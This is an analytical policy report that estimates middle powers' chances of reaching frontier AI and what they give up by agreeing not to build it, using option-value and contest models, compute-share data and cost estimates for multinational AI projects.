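# How likely a state is to reach frontier AI, and what that does to the price of its restraint

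## What does a state give up when it agrees not to build frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the standard rises as systems improve. Developers train these systems on thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power, or "compute", is scarce and expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier models as those that took more compute to train than any before them and that may endanger national security.

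Private companies do most frontier AI development, and the leading ones are American. O'Keefe (2024) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in *Chips for Peace*. Chinese developers come next, about seven months behind by the estimate that Finke (2026) adopts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The two countries also hold most of the world's AI compute. Elsewhere there are far fewer developers. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, put both below California's legal threshold for a frontier model, 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training.

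Companies, not governments, build frontier AI, so a state reaches the frontier when a developer on its territory does. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, call the countries that host such developers "frontier AI states". In January 2025 they put mainly the United States and China in this group, and thought France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates might join later. A state that agrees not to build frontier AI therefore promises not to run a frontier programme itself and to stop its companies from running one.

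Much of the debate concerns "middle powers", a term writers use in different ways. Here it means an advanced economy other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues instead include any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how others deploy the models, which brings in Kenya and Nigeria. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) defines them as countries that cannot compete with the two leaders in AI but still want to influence it. It may well be true that none of them can compete, but putting that in the definition would decide in advance how likely such a state is to catch up, which this report needs to estimate. The economic definition is therefore better here.

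### Why anyone would pay a state that is behind

Proposals to limit frontier AI usually rest on a fear of catastrophe from misuse or loss of control. If the danger crosses borders, it matters little whose laboratory it comes from. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next closest actor would likely catch up in a couple of years. To the related objection that leaders will refuse to stop if others can then overtake them, their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and cloud access would not need every state to sign.

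The estimate of a couple of years is uncertain. It is based on the current gap between models that are all still improving, and a follower that can no longer copy a leader's newest methods might slow down. In Finke's more concrete version of the worry, a state outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building data centres to house them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete, so Finke recommends that members be able to leave the agreement with four months' notice.

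One answer to the worry is an agreement in which some states accept limits on AI development and others give them benefits on condition that they comply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested that access to safe AI could draw countries into a governance regime. Three later proposals differ on which states would abstain.

- The clearest trade is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research organisation's sketch of a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and non-members would stop training frontier models in return for benefits.
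- Scher and colleagues would have every state abstain, the United States and China included, from any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- O'Keefe would let member states go on building under common safety rules, and would keep non-members from developing or possessing high-risk frontier systems.

Forethought's proposal would give a non-member "in good standing" cheap, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI-related products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the equity. The project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for these states, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If 180 states qualified, each would get about 0.03 per cent of the project from the equal half. The note is labelled work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Scher and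 colleagues are less specific. They mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions available if needed. O'Keefe lists options ranging from subsidised model access to cash, and says the benefits are meant to compensate states for the burdens of the rules.

### What the option is worth

Most states that would sign an agreement not to build frontier AI have no frontier programme to close. They would be compensated for giving up the freedom to try, and the value of that freedom can be worked out in a few steps.

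Four quantities, all in the same unit, describe what is at stake for a state considering a serious attempt to build frontier AI. *F* is the value to the state of having frontier AI. *N* is the value of having a near-frontier system, one that trails the best by months to about two years. *A* is the value of the fallback, which is what the state has without trying. It consists of foreign models the state can buy and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *C* is the cost of the attempt. The fallback varies by country. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in most of the world but not in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, as Dennis and colleagues record.

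The attempt reaches the frontier with probability *p*, the success chance. It ends just behind the frontier with probability *q*, the near-miss chance. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *p* − *q*, it fails and the state is back at its fallback. It pays the cost in every case. On average, then, the attempt leaves the state with

*pF* + *qN* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*A* − *C*.

A state that never tries has *A*. Subtract *A*, collect terms, and the gain from trying is

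*p*(*F* − *A*) + *q*(*N* − *A*) − *C*.

This expression includes only improvements over the fallback. A country with excellent access to foreign models therefore gains less from building its own than a country with poor access, even if their engineers are equally likely to succeed.

The gain can be negative, but the value of the freedom to try cannot, because nobody has to use an option. A government that expects to lose by the attempt simply does not make it. So the option value is

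*O* = max(0, *p*(*F* − *A*) + *q*(*N* − *A*) − *C*).

Suppose *F* − *A* is 2,000 units, *N* − *A* is 150, *C* is 100 and *q* is 0.4. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Success chance *p* | *p*(*F* − *A*) | *q*(*N* − *A*) | Cost *C* | Gain from trying | Option value *O* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
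| 0.02 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 60 | 100 | −20 | 0 |

A state with a 0.10 chance of success gives up something worth 160 units, while a state with a chance of 0.02 or less gives up nothing. Between those points, each additional 0.01 adds 20 units to what the state gives up. These figures count the value of a near miss, in which the state ends up with a near-frontier system. Without that value, the attempt would break even only at a success chance of 0.05. How much a near-frontier system is really worth is a separate question.

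The formula covers an agreement that rules out the whole attempt. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose lies below the compute they list for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations) and for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>), so signatories would give up models that fall just short of the frontier as well as frontier models. A ban on frontier training alone might leave a state free to run a smaller, cheaper programme, and its loss would then be *O* minus the value of that programme.

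The formula treats the attempt as a decision for today, which leaves out the value of waiting to learn more. Suppose a government thinks its success chance is equally likely to be 0.10 or zero. An attempt now has an average success chance of 0.05 and is worth 60. If the government can find out which is true before it spends anything, it will try only in the good case, where an attempt is worth 160, so the option is worth 80. A permanent promise gives up that extra 20 too. Finke expects signatories to want a way out of any agreement, because their views of AI's risks and benefits will change faster than in other policy areas, and recommends a fixed period with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A state that can leave keeps part of its option, so it has a weaker claim to be paid for all of it.

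Some inducements change the value of what a state gives up by agreeing not to build. Dennis and colleagues divide inducements into access to AI systems, a share of the financial proceeds, and resources for development such as compute and training know-how. Money doesn't change the state's chance of success unless the state spends it on chips. Model access improves the state's fallback. Development resources raise its chance of success, and Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work in which shared technology narrows the gap and draws a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. In the example, resources that lift *p* from 0.02 to 0.05 turn a worthless option into one worth 60, so the donors have raised the price of the restraint they are trying to buy. O'Keefe raises a related concern, that a state might leave the agreement and keep the compute and the models.

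Ordinary benefits may not be enough for a state with good odds of reaching frontier AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use AI's gains in diplomacy, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, in which the giver hands over enough to change the balance of power between the two sides. Its example of a state that might hold out for power-sharing is China, which already has an advanced programme to lose. The essay does not imply that a country with a two per cent chance of reaching frontier AI could get the same terms.

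### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

"How likely is this country to build frontier AI?" can refer to at least three quantities. The first is the success chance *p*, the probability that the country builds frontier AI if it makes a serious attempt. The second is *p* multiplied by the probability that the country makes a serious attempt. The third is the government's own estimate of *p*.

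A state's true chance of reaching frontier AI determines how much the option to build it is worth. But the government will negotiate using the chance it believes it has, so that belief determines what it asks for in return for giving up the option. The risk to everyone else is the chance that the state tries to build frontier AI multiplied by the true chance that it succeeds.

Suppose two states have the numbers above. The first would have a 0.10 chance of success if it tried, but it has so little political interest in a programme that the chance it tries is only 0.05. Its option to build is worth 160, and other countries face a probability of 0.005 that it reaches the frontier. The second state's chance of success is only 0.02, but its government believes it is 0.10 and is 90 per cent likely to try. Its option is worth nothing, but it will still ask for 160, and other countries face a probability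 of 0.018 that it reaches the frontier, more than three times as high as for the first state. If an outsider looked only at the true odds, it would offer the second government nothing, and that government would probably start building.

A government that overrates its chances of reaching frontier AI asks for more in return for restraint, and is also more likely to try to build it if the talks fail. Finke comes close to this point in suggesting that one could model the most important states as rational actors, each with beliefs about AI's risks, its benefits and the state's own chances of getting there first. Finke describes these considerations but does not build the model. A real negotiation would be harder still, because a government can claim more confidence than it has.

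### The disputed prize

The argument so far treats *F* as known, but it is uncertain. Dennis and colleagues report that some economists expect AI to raise growth modestly, while others want governments to plan for automation that greatly speeds up growth within a decade. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists what might follow once somebody builds AGI. The first possibility is "Not much", in which bottlenecks get in the way, competitors soon catch up and real-world effects come slowly. Chatham House notes that claims of a historic shift in power come notably from the large American AI companies, which have an obvious interest in being believed.

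The disagreement is large enough to outweigh everything else in the formula. With the success chance held at 0.10, the option is worth nothing if *F* − *A* falls to 200 and 1,960 if it rises to 20,000. A government that agreed with Scher and colleagues that racing to superintelligence risks human extinction would assign *F* a lower value, perhaps below the fallback, and might abstain without any payment.

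This analysis holds the prize, *F* − *A*, at 2,000 units in order to study *p*, a state's chance of winning it. This choice is convenient because there is more evidence on *p*, but governments disagree about the size of the prize at least as much as about their chances.

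## How far behind are other states in chips, money and people?

A state's chance of reaching the frontier depends on its developers' access to chips, electricity, money and people who know how to train large models. Chips are the easiest to count, because few companies make them and customs offices record where they go. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced them by combining customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries.

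In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the two leaders' share of the compute needed to develop and deploy frontier AI at 90 per cent. That would leave other countries 10 per cent between them, little more than half the share the customs data imply.

### Why the estimates differ

CNAS took its figure from an earlier Epoch AI count of clusters of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the count, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the clusters in its dataset and China had 15 per cent. The dataset includes only clusters that researchers could find, so it probably misses many small and unannounced installations, which may make up much of what other countries have.

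Customs data make advanced AI chips easier to track because nearly all of them go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). But the data add up every chip delivered between 2022 and the middle of 2026, which hides changes over time. According to Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Other countries' 18 per cent is therefore an average over the whole period, and their share of the newest chips is probably smaller.

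The 90 per cent figure has also changed meaning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite CNAS in *Sovereign by necessity* when they write that two countries "control" about 90 per cent of this computing power, but Epoch's count only shows where the clusters are.

Estimates of China's share vary even more, from about 5 to 18 per cent, partly because they use different units. Epoch converts chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, which can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. China relies more on weaker chips, so it has 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent by computing power. Its chips also use more electricity for the same work, so its share is larger when compute is measured in gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's AI future, puts China at 11.5 per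 cent in gigawatts and at about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents for the same stock.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure for China. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, or 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate brings China's share to about 8 per cent.

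| Source | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Performance of known clusters, by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | Computing power of chips supplied since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% |
| 何 | Number of AI chips | – | about 18% |
| Epoch AI | Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Europe 2031 | Electricity use of AI chips | – | 11.5% |

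The numbers for the rest of the world are small on any of these measures. Europe 2031 puts all of Europe at roughly 5 per cent, and ABP Live, an Indian news site, puts India at 1.6 per cent.

### Hosting chips, owning them and using them

Even these shares can overstate a country's position, because the chips on its territory may belong to a foreign company and run foreign models. The United Arab Emirates is the best example. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is building a campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, which it will operate with several American companies. One gigawatt of that is Stargate UAE, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as its user. A count by location will assign the whole campus to the Emirates. The Abu Dhabi government's own "sovereign" cloud is much smaller, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion according to CNAS, and its operator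 is Oracle, another American company.

A host can tax the operator of such a site, ask for reserved capacity or threaten to close the site. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to restrict AI access for a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. But to train a rival to OpenAI's models on OpenAI's cluster, the host would need the American companies' consent or would have to seize the cluster. A seizure would probably work only once, because the replacement chips would also have to come from American suppliers.

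Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Part of the 18 per cent that went to other countries therefore belongs to these companies, and those countries' own developers can count on less than the full 18 per cent.

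A developer doesn't have to own chips, though. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of China's compute in overseas data centres. A Canadian or Korean company could rent too if it had the money and found a seller, but IFP, an American think tank, reports that the large cloud companies cannot meet the demand they already have. The US government also influences who can rent. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

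The most useful measure of a state's chance of reaching the frontier is how much compute a single developer there can command. By Epoch's comparison, xAI, one of the leading American developers, had about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, roughly the same share as the smuggled chips. India's 1.6 per cent is spread across every company and public body with chips in the country. If the government could put all of it behind one developer, that developer would have about half as much as xAI had. Europe's 5 per cent would be enough on this measure, but it belongs to many private owners under many governments.

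One large training run needs far less compute than a whole frontier programme, which also has to run experiments beforehand and serve customers afterwards. *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience* (Yeh, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index as putting the world's stock of AI chips at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents. India's share would be about 270,000. If all of those chips worked on one model for 90 days at a third of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, some fourteen times California's legal threshold for a frontier model. India's difficulty is therefore less the number of chips in the country than their being spread among many owners, who bought them for other work.

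### The largest sites

Developers usually train their largest models on chips in one place, so the size of single sites matters too. Epoch ranks Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in the world. It belongs to SpaceX, which bought xAI. The plan in 2025 was for 550,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

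The European Commission wants to support "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. With the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, one gigafactory would equal about 250,000 H100s, less than a fifth of the American site at its planned size. That is small compared with the growth in American supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's in-house chips in the third quarter of 2026, or one gigafactory's worth every eleven or twelve days.

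In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) compared publicly reported sites and found that all of Europe's major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI site in operation.

Bigger projects are planned for 2028. Epoch's list includes a one-gigawatt campus in France with close to 500,000 chips and Mistral as a user, and a three-gigawatt site in South Korea. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the French project and a similar one in Australia to match, at best, what the leaders built years earlier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that if the trends it measured continue, the largest system in 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Many announced sites, including American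 ones, never reach their full size.

### Power, chip supply, money and people

A determined government could do more to narrow the gap in electricity than any other gap. Europe 2031 estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity worldwide at the start of 2026, and that Europe will have around 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that getting a site running quickly matters more than the price of its electricity. In their model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if its power price doubled. The United States and the Emirates rank highest, largely because big projects move fastest there, and Germany ranks last. India would rise from fifth place to second if it could build a year faster,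 and governments can influence building speed through permits and grid connections.

Chip supply is harder to influence. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. According to Epoch, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country's share of new sales falls by 60 per cent if it buys the same amount of computing power this year as last. Factories cannot expand quickly, so a country that wants to buy more has to outbid another buyer. Nvidia, for example, had already made a quarter of a million H200 chips for China when it reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its newest chips for American customers, according to IFP.

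The gap in money is wider than the gap in power. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, according to the figure Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. Yeh reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure excludes government funding. Among other countries, the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment in national AI programmes that CNAS found. Outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, less than a thousandth of what the American companies will spend in 2026 alone. That comparison understates the gap, because the CNAS totals include money that governments have announced but not yet spent.

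Customs records don't track researchers, so the evidence on people is indirect. One measure is the number of notable language models that each country's developers release, since every model needs a team able to complete a training run. For 2025, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that uses Epoch's data, shows 104 from the United States, 62 from China, 9 from South Korea, 6 from Europe and 2 from the United Kingdom. The count is only a rough guide to skill, because it weights small and large models equally and a good team without chips will release little. Still, South Korea comes third with no major known data centre, which suggests that it is shorter of chips than of people.

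### What national programmes are building

Many governments have responded to the gap with "sovereign AI", which CNAS defines as government-backed work on domestic compute, models or data that involves substantial public investment. CNAS's index listed one project in January 2023. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 in 67 countries, with 41 new ones in the first half of 2026.

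The number of projects is a poor measure of how close a state is to the frontier. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud counts as one project, and so does a $4.2 million computing centre at the University of Cape Town. One French entry is a partition of a public supercomputer with 112 AI chips. Forty per cent of the countries in the index have only one project. India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan are among the few places with working programmes for all three of compute, models and data.

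Compute infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026, up from 62 per cent in the previous six months. These projects only partly reduce states' dependence on other countries. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and more than three-fifths of all infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, usually an American one.

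Most governments that sponsor models adapt an existing open-weight one to their own language and data. About 40 per cent of the projects now train a model from scratch, a new high. CNAS says that all of these lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, at least forty times as many.

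Models behind the frontier can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, and the adapted version translates the canton's confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models. A government that wants AI for this kind of work would give up very little under an agreement that banned only frontier training.

### The strongest developers outside the two leaders

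South Korea's A.X K1 is among the most ambitious national models. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch under a government programme and published it in December 2025. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion at a time, a common design that reduces the computation needed to run large models. SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. If all 1,536 had run at full speed throughout, they would have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the California threshold. Colossus 2, at its planned size and full speed, could perform that many in under two hours.

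Mistral and Cohere are private companies, and both have stayed below the same threshold. Mistral has the stronger position in the CNAS index, where its models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common foundation for national models, after Meta's Llama. In two years, its planned place at the French campus would give it access to a site as large as those American developers already use. The Emirates has money and will have a lot of compute within its borders, but at least one of its national model projects starts from Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

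On the public leaderboard that CNAS consulted in July 2026, virtually all the top models came from American and Chinese companies. Tests of Kimi K3 give some sense of how far behind other models are. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an assessment in which the British and American governments' AI testing institutes had models try to exploit 41 recent flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. A.X K1 and many of Mistral's models are also open-weight, so they would presumably score no higher than 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

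These tests measured only hacking, and the institutes ran them with the closed models' safeguards switched off. The gap is narrower in general comparisons, where Yeh reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. But a developer in France, Canada, South Korea or the Emirates would first have to catch up with Kimi K3, whose makers are still behind the leading developers.

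## What would a serious attempt cost, and could a group of states afford it?

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that closing that gap would cost about $500 billion over four years. Anton Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and usually advises middle powers to buy access to foreign models. He wrote the essay in June 2026, just after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, and cut off its own allies in the process. He proposes that a group of democracies set up one company, fund it mostly from their treasuries and copy the way American developers work.

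| Item | What the money buys | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Political support | help with electricity bills, payments to host regions and to people whom AI harms | 80 |
| Staff | about 3,000 people | 65 |
| Acquisitions | teams and technology from companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
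| Early compute | rented chips and existing public supercomputers | 25 |
| Power | grid upgrades and generation (10), electricity (3) | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents | American AI systems that write software, for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | | 486–511 |

Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", but he trusts the order of magnitude. Some of the smaller items don't quite add up. He sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year, who would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The $3 billion for electricity would pay for 5 gigawatts for only about a year at $70 a megawatt-hour. Neither discrepancy matters much, because chips and data centres make up more than half of the total.

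If Leicht's 3 million chips are like those in Colossus 2, they equal about 7.6 million H100s, 50% more than Google had at the end of 2025. He chose 3 million to match the planned build-out of one major American developer. His project would serve far fewer customers than such a developer, but he expects it to need more compute for research. He thinks it could release a frontier model about two years after launch if all goes well.

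### The bill next to company budgets and national incomes

Spread evenly over four years, the plan would cost $125 billion a year. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the latest guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft adds up to $720–740 billion of investment in 2026, most of it in computing infrastructure. The plan's yearly cost is about a sixth of that, and a little less than Meta alone will spend. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent more than the whole plan would cost.

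Leicht calls such comparisons misleading, because these companies buy much of their compute to serve billions of users. But they show how quickly the standard rises. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost of his plan. If governments took two years to negotiate, the plan would cost about $900 billion.

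| Who pays | GDP, $ trillion | $125 billion a year as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 2.9% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | 2.9% |
| France | 3.6 | 3.5% |
| Canada | 2.3 | 5.4% |
| South Korea | 2.3 | 5.6% |
| Australia | 2.1 | 5.9% |
| EU, Canada and Australia | 26.9 | 0.5% |
| The same plus the UK, Japan and South Korea | 37.8 | 0.3% |

The GDP figures for South Korea and Australia are 2026 forecasts from Denar.mk's *Ранг-листа на економиите во светот* (2026), and those for the other individual states except Canada are 2026 forecasts from Zakon.kz's *Глобальная экономика* (2026). Canada's figure is its 2025 GDP, from World Report Now's *GDP by country*. The EU figure, $22.5 trillion, is an older forecast from Statistics Times' *United States vs EU economy* (2026).

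Leicht thinks a coalition could quickly bring together the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for their security. Even without them, the coalition would pay only half a per cent of its GDP each year.

The cost is several times heavier for a single state. Leicht says no government could fund the project alone, though he also compares the total to special debt packages Germany has taken on. So Germany could perhaps borrow the money if its voters agreed. It would still have to find 5–6 gigawatts of data-centre power, well over twice what all of Europe is due to have by the end of 2026. It would also face any American retaliation alone. Leicht wants to spread the data centres across countries with spare power or fast construction, such as Norway, France and Australia.

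Governments would own the company, so they would recover some of the money if it succeeded. Even so, Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury would happily pay its share today, since nobody can say who would buy the model. He expects the plan will not happen.

### A cheaper blueprint

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. They expect the partnership's infrastructure to cost tens of billions of dollars, not hundreds.

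The partners would pool three things:

- **Compute.** The EU plans five gigafactories by 2027, and it already has public supercomputers such as Jupiter in Germany, with 24,000 chips.
- **Talent.** Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China.
- **Data.** Members would share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, which American companies each pay for separately.

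The argument for pooling compute is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so each member's share of the bill falls as more join. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that the partnership could spend less than the leaders because it would not have to pursue profits or market share, and could concentrate on general-purpose models instead of trying to replace every foreign supplier at once. It could also invest in new methods, since further progress may depend on better algorithms as well as more compute. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier for less money.

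Those two companies are better evidence for *q*, the chance of ending just behind the frontier, than for *p*. Abecassis and colleagues themselves describe both companies' performance as below the frontier, and *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind it. The talent figure also overstates the talent available to the bridge powers, because it includes researchers who left for the United States years ago. Citations reflect published research and are weak evidence of who can run a very large training project.

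The two cost estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's figure also includes the experiments before a training run, compute for the developer's own coding agents, staff and political support. The five gigafactories would hold about half a million chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks the project needs.

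The cluster estimate may also be too low even if its growth rate is right. It starts from $3 billion in 2025 and grows 1.9-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the hardware cost of the leading system in March 2025 at $7 billion, which would grow to about $48 billion in 2028 at the same rate. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their projections are unreliable and cite forecasts several times higher.

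### How the odds depend on the budget

The first section treated the success chance as a fixed number, but a state can raise it by spending more. Economists model rivalries such as lobbying and patent races with a "contest success function", which turns every contender's effort into a chance of winning. In the most common version, contender *i* spends effort *x<sub>i</sub>* and wins with probability

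*p<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub><sup>r</sup>* / (*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + … + *x<sub>n</sub><sup>r</sup>*).

The power *r* determines how much greater effort improves a contender's odds of winning. When *r* is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket. When *r* is 2, a contender that spends twice as much as another is four times as likely to win.

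Suppose a state competes with four companies that each spend 100 units a year, where 100 units equal the $125 billion a year in Leicht's plan. The companies' budgets are invented.

| State's budget | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ($125 billion a year) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 11% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 1 ($1.25 billion a year) | 0.25% | 0.0025% | 0.000025% |

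A small budget hardly changes the denominator, so the state's chance is roughly proportional to its effort raised to the power *r*. A state that cuts its budget to a tenth cuts its chance to about a tenth when *r* is 1, a hundredth when *r* is 2 and a thousandth when *r* is 3. For most countries in the CNAS index, the entire disclosed total is smaller than the single-year figure in the table's bottom row.

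By the same arithmetic, states raise their odds by pooling their money only if *r* is greater than 1. If five states can each spend 20 units and *r* is 1, each has a 4 per cent chance on its own, and the chance that one of them wins is 20 per cent, the same as for a joint programme. If *r* is 2, the five separate programmes have a combined chance of less than 5 per cent, while a joint one has 20 per cent.

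Nobody knows the value of *r* for frontier AI. The fixed costs that Abecassis and colleagues describe suggest that it is above 1, since a budget too small for one competitive training run buys little. Leicht's view that a half-funded project is not worth starting implies the same. But Meta has spent more than almost anyone and still struggled to reach the frontier, so high spending clearly doesn't guarantee success.

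The value of the option also depends on the budget. If the prize is still *F* − *A* = 2,000 units, a near miss is worth nothing and *r* is 2, a budget of 100 gains 2,000 × 0.20 − 100 = 300 units on average. A budget of 50 gains about 68, and a budget of 10 loses 5 (5 − 10). The attempt breaks even at a budget of about 20. The option is worth nothing to a state that cannot spend that much, even if its economy is large compared with its neighbours'.

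The formula is better for comparing budgets than for predicting the odds. It assumes a single winner, but several companies can share the frontier, so it may understate a well-funded state's chance of joining them. It also treats the rivals' budgets as fixed. With *r* at 2, if each of the four rivals raised its spending by 60 per cent, about what Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies, and the state stayed at 100, the state's chance would fall from 20 to about 9 per cent.

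### What money does not buy

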